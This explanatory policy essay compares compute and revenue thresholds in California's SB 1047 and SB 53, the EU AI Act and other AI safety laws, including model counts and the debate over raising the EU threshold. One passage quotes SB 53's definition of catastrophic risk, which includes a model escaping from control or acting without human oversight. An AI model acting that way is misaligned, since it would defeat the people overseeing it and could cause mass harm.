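Wiener wanted the cost limit to be a guarantee for startups. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, as Transformer reported in *Wiener*. In a letter on 1 July to two of the bill's main opponents, the startup investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, he presented the $100 million test as an amendment made to protect startups (Wiener, 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). A founder who would never spend that much on one model could ignore most of the bill, and no agency could later change this. Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold by arguing that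 every publicly released model was below it and that current evidence showed these models could not cause critical harm.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the thresholds were "arbitrary and shifting". The firm claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above $100 million, because many had raised more than that from investors to fund training. But the bill counted the computing cost of a single model, and a company can spread $100 million over several models and years. The firm also complained that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. This was a fair criticism of the July text, and Wiener responded with the $10 million minimum, one of the changes in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

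The firm's best argument was a comparison with the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" using a performance limit that a modern smartphone would exceed. A fixed number of operations, like the one in Biden's order, becomes outdated in the same way, so the comparison is a good argument against the order. It is a weak argument against SB 1047, because a cost limit allows more computing as chips improve.

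Ben Horowitz, one of the firm's founders, objected to any compute threshold. SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* quotes him asking on a podcast, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" SB 1047 set no maximum size. The developer of such a model would have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit, and could have released the model unless it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Horowitz's objection is stronger as a complaint about cost and delay, though a company already spending over $100 million on computing could probably have borne both.

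In a July 2024 paper cited by SecurityWeek, Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face added that developers were getting more out of smaller models, and that widely used products could do harm without crossing the threshold. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly the right models, but he thought they were the best measure available and that their flaws did not justify doing nothing.

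Hooker's objection to compute thresholds also applies to the cost test, because the price of a training run is no better a measure of danger than the number of operations. The test's main use was to exempt small companies, and it did that well.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill was too broad because it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence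 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

He is right that SB 1047 left a gap for small models. It had no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models, and even the abandoned performance test would have missed most specialised models, because it measured general ability. But that gap is a reason to add a rule for small models, not to leave the largest ones unregulated. His complaint about basic functions applies better to laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, than to SB 1047, because a model that can help build a weapon can do so wherever a company deploys it.

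### SB 53's two tiers

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its June 2025 report rejected reliance on any single metric and cited Annex XIII as an example of a flexible approach. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and still uses 10^26 operations as its starting point.

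AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The law therefore excludes specialised models of any size, whereas SB 1047 covered any AI model above its limits.

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. This rule matters more as developers do more of their training after the initial run.

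A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. A startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model therefore appears to fall outside the law, and SB 53 needs no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

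| Subject | Every frontier developer | Further duties above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report on releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
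| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following its own framework |
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Internal use of models | None | Send the Office summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel |

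"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. A smaller frontier developer must report such an incident but need not publish any assessment of the risk beforehand.

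### How the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million

The 8 July 2025 draft of SB 53 applied to every "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. It let the attorney general redefine that term by regulation from 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups, according to *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July.

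Amendments of 5 September raised SB 53's revenue threshold to $500 million. They also removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September analysis that these changes were a response to the bill's opponents.

The September amendments raised the revenue threshold but also created the lower tier, which extended the law to some companies that the July version had left out. A company with revenue of $50 million that trained a frontier model had no duties as a developer under the July version, but has the basic duties under the final law. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million benefited most, because they no longer need a safety framework.

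Another September change, which bears directly on Newsom's veto, limited the law to models above 10^26. Under the July draft, a company that had trained one such model also had duties for its other foundation models, although its safety protocol could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

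### The yearly review

The September amendments also took away the attorney general's power to change the definitions. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether and how to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider:

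- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them;
- how simple it is to determine who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

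The Assembly committee expected that the department might propose criteria based on what models can do. However, measures such as compute and revenue fit the preference for early, simple and verifiable tests better than benchmark scores do.

California now needs a new statute to make any change, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act. California's approach protects companies from an overactive regulator but makes the law slow to adapt.

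### What cost and revenue each measure

The two tests can give very different results for the same model, because one depends on the cost of a single training run and the other on the revenue of the company behind it. The examples below assume that 10^26 operations cost $40 million.

| Developer and model | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $2 billion in revenue; 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $60 million | Not covered | All duties |
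| Startup with no revenue; 3 × 10^26 operations for $120 million | All duties | Basic duties only |
| Company with $2 billion in revenue; 8 × 10^25 operations for $32 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Cheaper computing would have raised the effective computing threshold under SB 1047, because that bill's test depended on training cost. But SB 53's threshold stays at 10^26 operations, so more companies can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper, and those with modest revenue join the lower tier.

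A company can apply the revenue test before it starts training, because it already knows last year's revenue and does not need to estimate cloud prices. The test also puts the most expensive duties on companies that can afford them, which was the committee's main reason for having two tiers. The law counts all revenue, including that of affiliates, so a large company cannot avoid the upper tier by training its model in a small subsidiary. A carmaker or retailer with $500 million in sales would be in the upper tier with its first frontier model.

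The main objection to the revenue test is that revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. A startup can train a frontier model with investors' money long before it has many customers. Andreessen Horowitz, arguing in a letter about SB 1047 that startups needed protection, wrote that many had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Under SB 53, such a company could release a model as capable as its largest competitors' without publishing a safety framework or a risk assessment, whereas a training-cost test would have covered it. A combined rule could have applied the full duties to any developer that exceeded either a revenue limit or a training-cost limit, though it would have burdened some well-funded startups.

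New York and Illinois have followed California with their own AI safety laws. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener lists SB 53 as the country's first. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold as SB 53. Developers above that threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time.

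## Which models each rule covers in 2026, and the dispute over raising the EU number

One of these rules can cover a model that another does not, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the model. The table below applies all four rules to invented general-purpose models that their developers trained from scratch and sell in the EU.

| Model | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
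|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^25 FLOP; developer with billions in revenue | Covered: above 10^25 | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: below 10^26 |
| B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP; $150 million of computing; developer with $50 million in revenue | Covered: above 10^25 | Covered: above 10^26 | Covered: above both limits | Basic duties only: revenue below $500 million |
| C: 5 × 10^24 FLOP; 40,000 registered business users in the EU | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: below 10^26 | Not covered: below 10^26 |
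| D: 2 × 10^26 FLOP; $80 million of computing; developer with $2 billion in revenue | Covered: above 10^25 | Covered: above 10^26 | Not covered: computing cost below $100 million | All duties: revenue above $500 million |

Only the AI Act and SB 53 are in force in December 2026. Model A was trained with slightly less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer therefore has systemic-risk duties in Europe but none in California.

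Models B and D used the same amount of computing, but 10^26 operations cost $75 million for B and $40 million for D. SB 1047 priced computing at average market rates when training began, so D's developer most likely started later, after prices had fallen. The lower price alone would have exempted D from the bill, although its developer has forty times the revenue of B's.

Model C has four times as many business users as the Annex XIII threshold for presuming a high impact on the market, but that alone does not classify it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider has only the baseline duties for general-purpose models unless the Commission designates the model.

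The executive order would have required a developer to report a small biological model trained on DNA sequences with 5 × 10^23 operations, but the other three rules would probably not have applied.

### How many real models cross each threshold

CSIS used estimates of published models' training compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch AI's own list of models at or above 10^25 is longer, although it stops in mid-2025.

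| Count | Data up to | Above 10^26 | 10^25 to 10^26 | Probably above 10^25, no figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | May 2026 | 3 | About 15 | Not given |
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 2 | 23 | 8 |

The eight models without a figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, may explain part of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, its data explorer shows only models it has estimates for. The two counts also differ on individual models. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold. It gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is not among CSIS's three.

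These disagreements arise because the leading laboratories rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch can calculate it directly only when it knows, for example, the parameter count and the amount of data, or the chips and the training time. Epoch rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision.

For many of the others, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. Using models with known compute, it fits a curve between compute and score on each benchmark. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen2.5-72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. An error of the average size could also move GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26,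 enough to explain why the two counts put it on opposite sides of the American threshold.

Both counts are probably too low. Epoch names another 22 models that it believes were trained with less than 10^25 operations, but it can't rule out that they used more. CSIS's three do not include Anthropic's Mythos, although the same report describes the model's restricted release in April 2026 and its ability to find thousands of software flaws. Anthropic probably trained Mythos with at least 10^26 operations, since xAI used more than four times that for Grok 3, released in February 2025. Public counts also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Andrš (2026) says in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that these may still fall under the AI Act.

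Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. CSIS's count of three is well below the central projection. Companies may have done fewer large training runs than Epoch expected, but secrecy probably explains more of the gap.

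The counts support most of Clark's 2024 prediction that the EU would regulate far more companies than it anticipated. By mid-2025, twelve developers had a model on Epoch's list, and only two of them, xAI and Anthropic, had a model estimated above 10^26. His guess about Mistral also looks right, since Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25, though the margin is well within the error of such estimates. He was less accurate about European companies, because Mistral is the only one on the list. It is harder to say whether twelve is more than the EU anticipated without a forecast from the negotiators.

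### What CSIS concluded

CSIS found that the EU rules cover "more models, more risks, and a wider set of harms" than any current state law. The claim about models follows almost directly from the thresholds, since every model above 10^26 is also above 10^25. The AI Act therefore covers any such model if its developer sells it in the EU.

The EU's code of practice covers the same dangers as SB 53, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The levels of harm differ even more. The state laws define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while in the EU a single death can be a "serious incident", which the code tells providers to report within ten days.

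The EU's rules cover more models, but Illinois is stricter about testing. Illinois requires outside evaluation of frontier models, while the AI Act itself lets providers test their own. Under the EU's code, providers are expected to use outside evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when they cannot find qualified ones.

Some details in the CSIS comparison differ from the legal texts:

- CSIS has SB 53 applying from January 2027. The law took effect in January 2026, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs*, an article for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest. New York's RAISE Act is the one that starts in January 2027.
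- CSIS gives SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold as 10^25 operations. The final bill set it at 3 × 10^25, so a company that fine-tuned a covered model with 2 × 10^25 would not have created a new one.
- CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. That is the condition for the upper tier, and a smaller company such as B's developer still has the basic duties.

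None of these errors changes the overall finding, but the last one makes California's law look narrower than it is.

CSIS also suggests that a power to reach smaller models could have eased the concern behind Newsom's veto of SB 1047. It points to an abandoned provision in a draft of SB 53. The provision would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature if he found that less wealthy developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. He could not have extended the law to those developers without a new statute. CSIS considers this process slower but more democratic than the EU's designation.

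The suggestion is only half convincing. Newsom warned about "smaller, specialized models", but the Commission can designate a small general-purpose model and not one built for a single narrow task. The Californian provision had the same limit because it belonged to a bill about foundation models. Newsom also objected that SB 1047 imposed strict standards whether or not anyone used a model in a risky setting, and designation would have extended those standards to more models. He later signed SB 53, which can be extended to smaller developers only through a yearly review, so he evidently did not require a designation power. But SB 53 also demands much less of developers, which may have mattered more to him.

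### The campaign to raise the EU threshold

By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher EU threshold to cover fewer models and ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules.

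The AI Act already allowed providers to contest the presumption, and the Commission explained how in its guidelines of the same month, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That met at least part of the experts' request, but the threshold did not change.

In February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, it had still not committed to a change, although MLex expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still sets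 the threshold at 10^25.

The EU threshold had not changed by late November. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November and discussed topics including technological developments, regulatory sandboxes and market surveillance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no proposal on the threshold in its account of the meeting. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

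### Where the proposal for 10^26 comes from

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-developed case for a higher number. It is one of six expert studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, and it recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 because the present one would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. It also calls for regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year. The Commission has not endorsed the recommendation.

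They name three considerations that should move the number, and these pull in different directions:

- Better algorithms allow developers to reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.
- Society may adapt to a capability, for example by using AI to defend against it, which is a reason to raise it.
- A regulator can assess only so many models, which is also a reason to raise it.

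The third point has become more pressing since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Epoch's list already had 33 models a year earlier. But the AI Act makes providers evaluate their own models, and the Commission can choose which models to examine closely, so its small staff is a stronger reason for setting priorities than for releasing providers from their duties.

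Epoch's figures also raise doubts about whether a 10^26 threshold would cover the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want. In mid-2025, it would have covered two models with a compute estimate, and at most ten if the eight models without one were all above the threshold. In Epoch's central projection, the total reaches ten around the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later, so it would have stayed between 10 and 20 for only about six to eight months.

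Training compute at the frontier has been growing four- to five-fold a year. At 4.6-fold, the rate Epoch uses, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half:

log 10 ÷ log 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years

By then, the new threshold would be as far behind the largest models as the old one is now. The twice-yearly reviews therefore matter more than the choice of 10^26.

Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, so the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and six models with estimates on Epoch's list would have exceeded it. Developers could not plan around such a threshold, and a leading laboratory could influence its competitors' duties by choosing when to disclose a large run. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react to breakthroughs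 but would leave companies less certain.

### The case for keeping 10^25

Because algorithms have improved, a developer can build a more capable model with 10^25 operations today than in 2023. If the aim is to supervise models that can do a certain amount of damage, a higher threshold would exempt some that are more dangerous than those the negotiators had in mind. Providers of harmless older models can already try to rebut the presumption, although they have the burden of proof.

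A higher threshold would also make the Commission rely more on designation. Model A would no longer fall under the presumption, and if it proved dangerous, the Commission would probably have to designate it using the criteria in Annex XIII. Yet the Commission gave work on those criteria a lower priority for 2026, in the same list that included the threshold review. Erben and colleagues treat designation as the safety net that allows the threshold to be imperfect, but it is untested, since the Commission has made no designation public.

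Raising the EU threshold would benefit European industry modestly. On Epoch's list, 23 models have training-compute estimates between the two thresholds, and two are European, both from Mistral. None is German. Most of the relief would go to American and Chinese developers, although it could matter a lot to Mistral and to any European company that wants to train at that scale.

The wording of the AI Act nevertheless supports a higher threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2024 is no longer near the state of the art. The Commission would have a sound legal basis for raising the threshold, but it would be wise to first publish a method for designating models.

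### Whether any compute threshold can sort models

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, argue that any compute threshold, whether set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, will cover some low-risk models and miss some dangerous ones, because operations measure only one part of training. Better data, distillation and new model designs can all substitute for computing. Google DeepMind's Griffin, for example, performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

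They also fear that thresholds will distort development. To avoid regulation, companies might favour designs that need less computing, or stop training just below the limit and release a model that makes more mistakes. This is plausible for a company whose model would end up near 10^25, but unlikely at the leading laboratories. xAI used 46 times that much for Grok 3, and a company that stopped at the EU threshold could hardly compete.

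American lawmakers have tried to cover efficient models that the thresholds miss. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models if their computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS points out that this rule would have missed small, powerful models made by any other technique. The final law omits it. A pending Michigan bill would cover models that cost over $5 million in computing if the developer had spent at least $100 million on models in the past year. That would take account of the experiments behind a cheap final training run, but it would also cover many unremarkable models from large companies.

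Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn oppose replacing compute with a test of many qualitative factors, which they say would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Their objection also applies to relying mainly on a list of criteria like Annex XIII. They ask regulators to choose metrics more carefully but do not name a better metric.

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, reply that the number only selects models for closer examination. Heim also co-wrote the study that recommends 10^26. Erben and colleagues add that other measures do worse at identifying capable models before release. In the EU, the first argument answers much of the criticism, because a provider can contest its classification and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

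Even as a first filter, a compute threshold needs accurate figures. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the AI Act and the American order both relied on companies' own reports, with no independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers calculate their compute both from their hardware and from their model's size and data, so that regulators can compare the results. Regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Uuk reports that in November 2026, three civil-society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims.

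The reply is weaker for SB 53, which has no second stage. A developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations cannot get an exemption by arguing that the model is harmless, and the state cannot add a dangerous model below that number without new legislation. The burden on developers of harmless models is fairly small, because the basic duties are mostly publishing information and reporting incidents. But SB 53 would not require a safety framework or incident reports for a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.
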